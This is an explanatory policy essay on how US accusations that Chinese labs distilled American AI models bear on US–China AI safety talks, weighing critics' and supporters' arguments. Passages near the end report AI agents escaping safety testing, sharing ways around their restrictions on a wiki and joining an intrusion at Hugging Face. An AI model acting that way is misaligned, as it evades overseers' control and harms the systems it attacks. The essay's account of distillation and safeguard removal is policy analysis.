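# How US accusations of Chinese AI theft affect US–China dialogue on AI safety

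## The accusations of Chinese AI theft and the channels for talking about AI safety

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American AI models on an industrial scale. American and Chinese officials then discussed AI during trade consultations that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as candid and constructive. By 26 September, after a summit in Washington, the two governments had announced a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

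Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon, or that its operators can no longer control, could do harm far from the country that built it. This is the usual reason for wanting Washington and Beijing to talk. US officials and AI companies increasingly describe securing frontier AI as a matter of stopping Chinese theft, a charge that Chinese officials reject. People disagree about whether this emphasis makes talks harder, partly because they use the word "theft" for quite different acts.

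### What "theft" covers

A trained model is a file of learned numbers called weights. Weight theft means copying that file, which lets the thief run the model without the developer's permission and train away its safeguards. The US government treats this as a serious threat. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reported that President Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 directs the military and intelligence agencies to protect frontier models from theft by foreign adversaries. A thief would most likely face the trade-secret statutes, and computer-intrusion law as well if they broke in over a network. But the main accusations of 2026 are about something else, so the claim that Chinese firms stole American AI usually does not mean that they copied a file of weights.

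Courts have more experience with stolen trade secrets. The leading AI case involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential files to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During the same period, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began founding another. The files described the systems Google uses to train and run its models: the architecture of its custom chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and a specialised network card. The department does not mention a trained model among the files.

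In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. § 1832) and seven of economic espionage (§ 1831). Theft of trade secrets carries up to ten years in prison per count. Economic espionage carries up to fifteen, and prosecutors must also show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. An FBI official called the verdict proof of theft "on behalf of China's government". On 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, let the trade-secret counts stand but threw out all seven espionage counts for lack of evidence of such intent or knowledge, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) explained. According to the ruling, quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the evidence showed a theft that was "ad hoc,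 disorganized and feeble".

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. The Justice Department has appealed to have the espionage counts reinstated, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding has appealed his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. A jury and a judge have found that the theft happened, but the Chinese state's part in it remains unproven. As The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* concluded, this is a serious but ordinary theft case without the espionage counts.

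Despite the ruling, Washington sanctioned Ding's company, the start-up incubator MiraclePlus and three linked entities on 19 October under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, according to a notice from OFAC (2026), the Treasury's sanctions office. The Act requires sanctions on foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, and these sanctions bar Americans from buying significant amounts of the entities' shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The Act does not require proof that a government was behind the theft, the element the prosecutors could not establish.

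The 2026 accusations centre on distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, records the answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. The weaker model learns to imitate some of the stronger one's skills, but the developer takes no files or blueprints, and the stronger model's weights stay on its owner's servers. Answers that include the chain of thought, the written working between question and result, are especially valuable because the weaker model can also learn the method from them.

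The complaint is about distilling another company's model at scale and against its terms, which US officials call "adversarial" distillation. Nobody in this dispute objects to distillation itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls it a widely used and legitimate training method, and notes that frontier labs routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. The law on adversarial distillation is much less settled than in Ding's case, as the Polish news agency PAP noted in Nasz Dziennik's *USA* (2026). Breaking a company's terms of service is primarily a breach of contract, though some of the alleged methods, such as paying with stolen credit cards, would be crimes whatever the purpose. Congress is considering a law aimed at the practice itself. The proposed Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would require the government to assess model-extraction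 attacks, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions on them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The bill suggests that its supporters think present law does not go far enough.

Chip smuggling differs from the other accusations because it typically involves no theft. Smugglers buy advanced processors and ship them to China in breach of export controls, the US legal limits on selling advanced chips, chip-making tools or model access to China. Prosecutors can prove this violation of US licensing rules with invoices and shipping records. The Next Web mentioned two such cases alongside Ding's: Taiwanese prosecutors detained an Nvidia employee in a smuggling investigation, and a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro faces charges over exports to China.

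### The accusations of 2026 and the evidence for them

AI companies made the first accusations. In February OpenAI told members of the House of Representatives' China committee that it had seen evidence of continuing attempts by DeepSeek to distil its models and those of other American labs, "including through new, obfuscated methods", as Defense One (2026) reported. DeepSeek is the Chinese lab whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in early 2025, partly because it seemed cheap. On 23 February Anthropic, the maker of Claude, made a similar accusation against DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. It counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google described an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini model the same month, according to Lawfare.

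These figures come from the companies' own records. Only the companies can see the traffic, and they compete with the labs they accuse, so outsiders have to take the attribution largely on trust. Even if the figures are accurate, they are better evidence that the Chinese labs broke the access rules than of what the labs gained by doing so. Measuring the gain would require knowing how much of the harvested text went into training and how well the resulting models would have done without it.

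The White House took up the accusation on 23 April in NSTM-4, a memorandum to the heads of federal departments (summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*). Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, wrote that foreign entities, most of them in China, were deliberately distilling American models on an industrial scale (AP, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*, 2026). He named no company. He promised that the government would share information with AI developers, help them coordinate, and look for ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. Lawfare doubted that this would worry China's labs. Trump was due in Beijing the following month, which also made the timing awkward.

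A State Department cable on the same subject followed. In July the accusations narrowed to one product, Moonshot's new Kimi K3, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. By then the two governments were preparing for the September summit, and Asia Times expected the risks of frontier AI and the protection of intellectual property to both top its agenda.

The most detailed public statement of the American case is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory of 8 September. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They alleged that these firms had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, across millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The firms allegedly reached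 the models through a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from, and spread their traffic over many providers so that none would notice the pattern. The agencies also said that some firms bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, and that Moonshot had extracted "significant" data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

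Two days later, Anthropic published a new report. The company named seven China-based labs and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba campaign, more than nine times the February total for three labs, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which relays an account in The Hacker News.

The accounts from several American companies and three agencies are fairly strong evidence that large-scale distillation took place. They describe similar conduct by an overlapping set of firms and are specific about the methods. Three other claims in the advisory seem weaker.

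One US claim is that distillation forms the "critical core" of the Chinese firms' model development. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the distillation campaigns. But a lab could collect a great deal of data and still owe most of its progress to its own engineering. China's commerce ministry credits the country's AI achievements to long-term research and investment.

Some of the advisory's details are also inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the American models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, so neither can have helped to train the original R1, which the agencies themselves date to early 2025. They may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models, but their dates for the distillation would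 still be wrong. The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled. This is an open-weight model, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download, run and modify, so training on its outputs takes nothing that OpenAI had kept back. These problems do not refute the main allegation, but they give sceptical readers reasons to question the advisory.

The agencies wrote that the six firms acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". They repeat this judgement in their section on attribution but don't give the basis for it in either place. "Likely" marks it as a judgement rather than a finding, and a government can be aware of a practice without having ordered, paid for or approved it. For diplomacy, this may still be the most important phrase in the document, because it extends a commercial complaint against six firms to the government with which the US would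 discuss AI safety. Ding's case is the one time prosecutors have had to prove a link to the Chinese government in court, and they have so far failed.

### Accusation, frame and measure

An accusation is a claim that somebody did something, for example that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on answers from Claude. Evidence could in principle show whether it is true. A measure is an act with practical or legal effect, such as closing an account, sanctioning an incubator or refusing an export licence. Theft framing means presenting the security of frontier AI mainly as a problem of Chinese theft, whether or not particular accusations are true. This framing could be lopsided even if every charge in the September advisory were accurate, because frontier developers face other risks too. Criminals and other states may want their models, insiders may leak them, customers may misuse them, and the models may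 behave in ways nobody intended.

Accusations of AI theft can be presented as a safety problem or as a national security threat, and Anthropic's February post does both. The company argued that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using AI to develop bioweapons or carry out cyberattacks, and that the threat "extends beyond any single company or region". A Chinese regulator could share that worry, at least in principle. The post also warns that foreign labs can feed the copied abilities into military, intelligence and surveillance systems, which is a much less promising way to start a conversation with Beijing. The three agencies' September advisory emphasizes the threat to "U.S. technological leadership".

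Journalists then tended to use stronger language than the government had. The April memorandum was about distillation, but Axios titled its report *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), and the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) described espionage and foreign entities "cracking into" American networks. Distillers mostly query a service that the companies sell, though often under false names. In September the agencies described violations of terms of use, while CyberScoop reported an effort to "illegally distill" American models. Qian, a commentator quoted by ASIS International, thought that such beliefs, substantiated or not, were leading Americans to see the technology competition "less as a matter of innovation, and more as one of national security".

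Theft framing overlaps with the familiar story of an "AI race", but someone can believe that the countries are competing for a lead that matters and also think that China is catching up mainly through its own talent. Export controls are policy measures that were in place years before the distillation charges, and their official rationale is what China's military could do with advanced chips. They would probably remain even if it turned out that no Chinese lab had ever distilled an American model. Because a chip ban and an accusation of theft may come from the same government in the same month, it is hard to tell what Chinese counterparts are reacting to when they complain.

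Companies can take some measures against distillation without accusing anyone. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, reports early evidence that new technical methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. The September advisory names six companies and a government, but it is not binding. The agencies only recommend that American developers watch for suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers and share intelligence with one another.

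### Track I, Track 1.5 and Track II

Diplomats classify contacts between rival countries by who takes part. In Track I, officials speak for their governments, and only they can make commitments, open a communication channel between agencies or change a rule. American and Chinese officials held Track I talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the US sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. In May 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a new government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

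The September incident channel also came out of Track I. It appears in the official texts under "super intelligence", the term the two leaders agreed to use, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The announced channel was still some way from a working arrangement. As of 17 November, public statements did not cover who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

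Track 1.5 dialogues mix officials with private experts, and the officials usually attend in a personal capacity. Nothing said there binds anyone, which is much of the appeal. An official can suggest an idea, hear how the other side reacts and report back without the government having proposed anything.

Track II dialogue brings together private experts and former officials. They can agree on definitions, work through technical problems and publish joint statements, including on red lines, meaning the capabilities, behaviours or uses of AI that the parties say must never be allowed. One example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of Chinese and Western scientists. Track II participants depend on governments or companies to carry out their recommendations, but they can often keep meeting when officials have stopped.

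An accusation of theft could affect Track I and Track II differently. Track I depends on political leaders, who can set a grievance aside during a summit if they want the meeting enough. Track II depends on many smaller decisions, such as whether a consulate issues a visa, whether a university or company lets its researcher travel, and whether the researcher thinks being seen with foreign colleagues is worth the trouble. After September 2026, each of these decisions may be more likely to keep a scientist at Alibaba or Moonshot from attending, even while the two governments are talking.

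## The case that theft accusations damage safety dialogue

Some critics think the accusations harm AI safety even if they are true. They argue that Chinese officials find it harder to accept an invitation to discuss the dangers of frontier AI when US officials present it as something China steals. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing, made this case in detail in September 2026. Western researchers have made similar arguments about the "AI race" narrative. These writers mostly discuss rivalry and sanctions in general and mention theft as one example at most, so their evidence on the effect of theft accusations is indirect.

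### Xiao Qian's essay

Xiao (2026) wrote *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* for American readers. The essay appeared in the magazine Foreign Policy, according to the editor's note on its Chinese translation, *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026). Tsinghua posted the translation on 3 September, five days before the NSA, CISA and FBI published their advisory.

Xiao begins by saying that the US and China seemed to be taking the risks of AI more seriously. In May, Trump and Xi agreed to restart government talks on AI after a two-year gap. In June, the Trump administration issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security. In July, Xi devoted one of the four parts of a speech in Shanghai to AI safety. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai had also begun to speak publicly about safety evaluation and artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can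 do most mental work as well as people can).

Distrust had grown over the same months. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, people in Washington argued over whether Chinese firms had distilled American models. Bessent suggested sanctions, and China's commerce ministry complained of double standards. The US restricted imports of Chinese humanoid robots and power inverters on cybersecurity grounds. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba banned the model internally. Xiao worries that these reciprocal actions could create "a cycle of escalation that could undermine the very dialogue" the governments had just agreed to restart.

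Xiao criticizes both governments. Washington says it wants to discuss shared risks, but also treats China's progress in AI as a strategic threat and keeps adding sanctions and export controls. Beijing asks for technical talks free of politics, but had not published an agenda or objectives, so the Americans proposed many of the topics.

Experts already discuss many of the technical questions at IDAIS and in other Track II meetings, so Xiao thinks the main obstacles are political. Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue, tone down narratives that treat every AI development as strategic rivalry, and protect technical exchange. To protect that exchange, Xiao suggests meeting online or in third countries, where experts could disagree openly without harming themselves, their employers or their chances of travelling later.

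Xiao would start the official talks with misuse by terrorists and criminals, which offers the clearest chance of early agreement. The talks could also cover wider social effects, such as those on children and jobs, and malfunctions of frontier models, which would have a technical working group that meets regularly. Xiao also wants the relevant agencies to name emergency contacts. When trust is low, one government may mistake the other's software failure for an attack and have little time to discover the mistake. On this view, distrust is itself a safety risk as well as an obstacle to talking about safety.

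Xiao's requests concern the timing and tone of US complaints about distillation, and do not include ending the complaints or the investigations. The September advisory fits these requests only partly. It imposed no sanctions or restrictions, but it presented distillation as a threat to American technological leadership two weeks before a summit. The sanctions on MiraclePlus are a clearer example of what Xiao hoped to avoid, because Washington announced them on 19 October, with an AI dialogue due in November.

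### Five ways an accusation could do harm

Xiao and the other critics describe several kinds of damage, which fit together into an argument with five steps:

1. The accusation makes American offers of safety cooperation look like a means of containing China.
2. Sanctions or threats of sanctions follow, and these invite retaliation.
3. Politicians and officials pay a higher price at home for meeting the other side.
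4. Researchers start to fear the consequences of taking part.
5. Beijing guards its own laboratories more closely, which leaves less to talk about.

Someone who doubts one step can still accept the others, because most of them could do harm alone.

*The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. In the July speech, Xi called for human control of AI but also objected to "overstretching the national security concept". Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, writes that Chinese officials have watched Washington cite national security to justify blacklists and export controls, and so fear it will use AI safety the same way.

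This is good evidence that the suspicion exists, but weaker evidence that accusations of theft cause it. Blacklists and chip controls came first and would be enough to explain it. Chinese experts also remained cautiously hopeful about the dialogue after the May summit, even though Anthropic, OpenAI and the White House had all made their accusations by then, according to the aisafetychina newsletter's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. And when the foreign ministry rejected the September advisory as "unfounded accusations or smears", it said in the same reply that the two countries should strengthen cooperation, according to Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*.

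**Sanctions and retaliation.** Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, warned in Reuters' *As AI grows more powerful, a U.S.-China feud threatens safety efforts* (2026) that China's retaliation "has the potential to scuttle" both the AI dialogue and the Trump–Xi meeting planned for 24 September. The article appeared on 24 July, two days after US officials accused Moonshot. Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions, the Commerce Department was investigating whether Chinese firms had illegally used advanced American chips, and there were reports that Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models.

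Triolo said this prediction depended on how many Chinese companies the US targeted and how it punished them. Triolo warned of retaliation for punitive measures, and an accusation mattered mainly because it might lead to them. The summit did go ahead, but that counts against the warning only if Washington had already punished the accused companies. Triolo had also criticized US policy well before the Kimi K3 dispute. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Triolo's 2025 essay in The Cairo Review, argued that a winner-takes-all view of AI had taken hold in Washington and was raising the risk of conflict, possibly over Taiwan.

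Beijing similarly distinguished between accusations and measures. On 9 September the commerce ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the US used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The ministry answered the accusation itself only with a rebuttal. So this step looks plausible where sanctions follow an accusation, and much weaker where nothing follows.

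**US politicians who call for cooperation with China on AI can face criticism at home.** Shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Senator Bernie Sanders called for more international cooperation on AI at a Capitol Hill panel that included two Chinese scientists. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". The head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, said that US lawmakers who called for regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard".

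Chinese advocates of safety rules can face the same problem. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan made life very hard for people in China arguing for guardrails. In May 2026, Xiao argued more generally in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that treating China purely as a rival may unite Americans but leaves less room for cooperation on shared risks.

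In these examples the critics of cooperation complained about Chinese influence and lost leadership rather than stolen models. An accusation of theft would probably make cooperation easier to attack, because the objection to meeting with people who stole from the US is simple to explain on television. But leaders can evidently withstand such criticism when they want to. In the same week that Transformer described Bessent's post, The Wall Street Journal reported that Washington and Beijing were considering official AI talks, with Bessent leading the American side. After the summit, Bessent counted the planned AI talks among its three most important achievements. A senator or a university president has less protection from such criticism than a treasury secretary carrying out the president's policy.

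Xiao wrote in a September essay that opportunities for Chinese and American researchers to meet directly have become increasingly limited, and asked for venues where taking part would not bring political, regulatory or reputational trouble. Fear of such trouble is hard to observe from outside, because a scientist who decides not to apply for a visa leaves no record, so testimony from a participant like Xiao is valuable. For the same reason, it is hard to say how many people stay away, or whether they are worried about distillation charges, visa rules or their own government.

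Some of the fear predates the accusations of 2026. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) already cited reports that Chinese AI leaders had been warned against travelling to the US. The dialogues did not stop either. Xiao wrote in May 2026 that Track II talks had "continued quietly", and Thorbecke counted a dozen Track 1.5 and Track II discussions since 2023. The same number of meetings would be less useful, though, if retired officials replaced the people who build models at DeepSeek or Alibaba.

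The travel warnings reportedly reflected worries that Americans would press Chinese AI leaders for confidential information or detain them as bargaining chips. Reuters also reported in July that Beijing was considering limiting overseas access to Chinese models in retaliation. Xiao's essay *Beyond the AI Race* describes a broader tendency in which "information-sharing becomes politically sensitive" once countries see AI as a contest.

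Closing off Chinese models would have a practical drawback. In July, Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models, used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 to contain an attack by an OpenAI agent that had escaped during safety testing. According to Reuters, the guardrails on closed American models were too strict for this work. Closing off Chinese models would also have a benefit, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after release and users can strip out its safeguards. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, told a Shanghai audience that month that developers should withhold models above some threshold of risk. A more guarded China might therefore release fewer dangerous models but also tell foreigners less about the ones it has.

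This step has the least direct support of the five. China has its own reasons to protect its laboratories now that their models are close to the best American ones, and it would probably increase that protection even without accusations from Washington.

### From an "AI race" to theft

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies the risks and governance of AI, makes a more basic criticism of how Americans talk about China. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of China racing the US to superintelligence, and through it to lasting dominance, "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", and does not think China has been behaving as if it were trying to win such a race.

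The Transformer article, by a co-author of Ó hÉigeartaigh's, contains much of the evidence. China's main blueprint for AI policy is about spreading AI through the economy and does not mention AGI. In the five-year plan published in March 2026, the government says only that the country will "explore development paths" for it. The government has not pooled the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would need. American companies have used the race to ask for things they wanted anyway. Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Opponents of a Californian bill that would have required safety tests warned voters that it would let China take the lead.

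Public plans are reasonable evidence of what the Chinese government wants, but they would not reveal a secret programme, and some of this evidence is getting old. Xiao's September essay describes the heads of two leading Chinese labs discussing AGI in public, and Amadori and colleagues cite a report that Alibaba's chief executive had made AGI the company's primary objective. The phrase "almost entirely" now seems too strong if it covers companies as well as the state.

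The story of a US–China AI race could also become true because people believe it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (October 2026) agree that China does not yet appear to be racing, "at any rate in public", but warn that it may feel compelled to start if the story spreads. If each government thinks the first to build superintelligence will dominate the other, caution begins to look like accepting defeat. Both then move faster, spend less on safety and keep more secrets, and each can cite the other's behaviour as proof that it was right.

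The triple risk in the paper's title is that a country that races could lose, provoke a war, or help build AI that nobody controls. Uncontrolled AI would endanger both countries, whoever was ahead. The paper also expects racing to make joint safety research much harder, which is why its argument matters for dialogue. That argument rests on the logic of arms races and on historical parallels. It gives good reason to expect the effect, but the paper does not measure whether American rhetoric has changed what Beijing does.

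Several parts of this critique also apply to theft framing. The accusers again have a commercial interest. OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied Washington against cheaper Chinese models, according to Reuters. Such models account for about 60 percent of the tokens that US companies use on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said leading American labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". Vice President JD Vance used both framings in a speech at the 2025 Paris AI summit, where he said some authoritarian regimes had "stolen and used AI" to strengthen their militaries and also warned against excessive regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes the speech and argues that this competitive logic reduces international coordination to "toothless declarations of principle".

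Accusing China of theft may damage a safety dialogue even more than describing AI development as a race. People who believe they are in a race have a reason not to slow down, but they could still discuss with the other side how to test a model for dangerous abilities. If they think the other side is a thief, they have a reason not to share what they know, and sharing what they know is most of what technical experts do at these meetings.

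The comparison fails because the charge about Kimi K3 concerns what a company did, so account records and network traffic can support or undermine it. "China is racing us to superintelligence" is a claim about a country's intentions, which people can argue about for years. Chan noted that the September advisory contained more detail than earlier US accusations. Talk of a race might also help cause one, but the charge can't cause the distillation it alleges because it concerns past conduct.

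Critics therefore cannot dismiss every accusation of theft as a "dangerous fiction". Their argument is stronger against American claims that go beyond the conduct of particular firms, such as the suggestion that Chinese AI in general depends on copying, or the advisory's unexplained judgement that Beijing probably knew.

### What silence would cost

If a company is copying American models, keeping quiet about it to protect a dialogue also does harm. Developers are less likely to stop a copying method they have never heard of. The September advisory was partly a warning to them, and China's Ministry of Commerce mentioned the advisory's defensive advice when publishing a reply, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). If Anthropic is right that distilled models tend to lose their safeguards, silence would also let a safety problem grow.

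Silence could also damage trust at home. If officials held back evidence of theft until after a summit and a newspaper found out, opponents of the talks would say, with some justification this time, that the administration had traded American technology for a meeting. The next meeting would then be politically harder to hold, which is one of the harms the critics want to prevent. The government also cannot promise silence, because the companies hold most of the evidence. Anthropic, for example, could have published its September report without any government advisory.

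Most critics ask for something more modest. Xiao wants restraint just before a dialogue. Thorbecke wants to keep safety talks separate from the economic dispute, so that nobody trades chip access for promises about catastrophic risk. Imran Khalid, in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026), points to dangers that have nothing to do with theft. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents posted about 18,000 messages on a defunct German wiki, where they shared ways around their restrictions, and nearly 700 agents later took part in the intrusion at Hugging Face. No Chinese model, laboratory or engineer caused either incident. Distillation may still be harmful, but arguing over Kimi K3 leaves less time to discuss agents that escape from tests.

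Officials could address much of this criticism without hiding anything. They could send technical warnings to developers as soon as they have them, publish charges against named firms when the evidence is ready, and leave out claims about the Chinese government that they are not prepared to support. Sanctions are harder to schedule. Trump and Xi met in May and September 2026, and their governments planned an AI dialogue for November. Delaying sanctions for a few weeks before each meeting would have been manageable, but a two-month delay before each would have covered most of the time from March to November, and either government could have extended it by proposing another meeting.

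## The case that security measures and safety cooperation can proceed together

The timing of sanctions would matter less if the two governments could keep their disputes out of the safety talks, and several American analysts think they can. None of these analysts asks Washington to loosen its export controls, and some want much tighter ones. They still favour talking to Beijing about dangerous models, though their reasons differ and sometimes conflict.

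### Keeping the talks separate

The most modest proposal comes from Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, in a July 2026 commentary for Brookings. They want technical experts from government agencies in both countries to meet regularly and share how they assess and reduce a short list of risks: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable systems that could do catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure.

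Export controls and Chinese access to the most capable American models would stay off the agenda. Chinese access was an issue at the time. In April Anthropic had announced that its Claude Mythos model could find unknown flaws in software, and it let selected organisations use the model to secure their systems. None of them was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access.

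MacCarthy and Schonander would hold the US to this separation as well. They argue that American officials should not use the talks to limit what Chinese models can do or to push China away from open-weight models, because Beijing would suspect the US of trying to hold back its industry. Paul Triolo had suggested that the two governments use the dialogue to define red lines, including one on model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is too ambitious for now, so their plan would keep theft out of the talks, at least at first.

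They credit the framework to Matt Sheehan, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who explained it more fully nine days later in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). Under what Sheehan calls "AI safety in parallel", each government takes safety measures for its own reasons and compares notes with the other, without trading concessions.

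This kind of cooperation should require less trust than a treaty because a government loses less if the other side cheats. A treaty might, for example, commit both governments to delaying their most powerful models by six months. Each would give up a lot by waiting, and might find it worthwhile only if the other waited too. If China trained its model in secret, the US would have lost six months and gained little safety. Each government would therefore want inspections, or a very good reason to believe the other, before it signed.

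The US benefits from testing AI models for the ability to design pathogens even if China runs no such tests. If Chinese officials lie about their own testing, they may mislead US officials, but the US will not have made any concession in return. Its main risk is the information its officials disclose in the talks.

MacCarthy and Schonander give the example of the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government's policy depended on the other's, so the diplomats only had to negotiate when and how to announce the shared position.

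Sheehan argues that a Chinese official's claim to take a risk "very seriously" proves little, but that a long technical conversation often reveals whether anyone has thought hard about the risk and begun to build safeguards. Without this information, each government will tend to assume that the other is ignoring safety to win. Sheehan would refuse if Beijing offered safety measures only in exchange for looser chip controls, because a government that sees safety as a concession will do the work half-heartedly.

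Parallel action can only produce measures that each government already has a reason to take alone. That includes a good deal of testing, but probably not a long slowdown, which neither is likely to want unless the other joins. Sheehan accepts that the approach "might well prove insufficient". Each government also still has to decide what to disclose, and theft accusations make this harder because an American official who thinks the Chinese delegation has come to collect secrets will disclose very little.

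### Pressure first, agreement later

Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, wants narrow safety talks and much tighter export controls at the same time. McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written shortly before the May summit, that Beijing sees safety talks mainly as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up, and cites the failed Geneva meeting of 2024 as evidence. As long as China thinks it can close the gap, it has little reason to accept limits on its AI, and nobody could verify that it was keeping to them.

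McGuire would therefore widen the US lead, which was then about eight months. Chinese firms can still buy some American chips, rent others through the cloud, smuggle them through third countries, or make their own with American tools. If Washington closed these loopholes, McGuire thinks the lead could grow to 18 to 24 months. China would then have more to fear from American AI and might accept a deal that put even modest limits on it. McGuire expects controls to have such a large effect because China would produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as US firms in 2026.

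As part of this argument, McGuire describes an "aggressive campaign to steal U.S. AI technology" that includes both distillation and chip smuggling, although smugglers usually buy their chips rather than steal them. McGuire treats the campaign as evidence of what Beijing wants, and so as a reason to apply pressure, but not as a reason to refuse talks. Bessent made a related point during the Beijing summit, saying that Beijing was interested in guardrails because the US was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

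MacCarthy and Schonander cite McGuire to show that China hawks can support safety talks, and McGuire agrees that the talks should not cover export controls. But McGuire also wants the controls to weaken China's bargaining position in the talks. A Chinese official who read both proposals could reasonably suspect that the friendly technical exchange MacCarthy and Schonander propose was the first stage of McGuire's plan. The two proposals are compatible in principle, but the more openly Washington follows McGuire's, the harder it becomes to reassure Beijing about MacCarthy and Schonander's.

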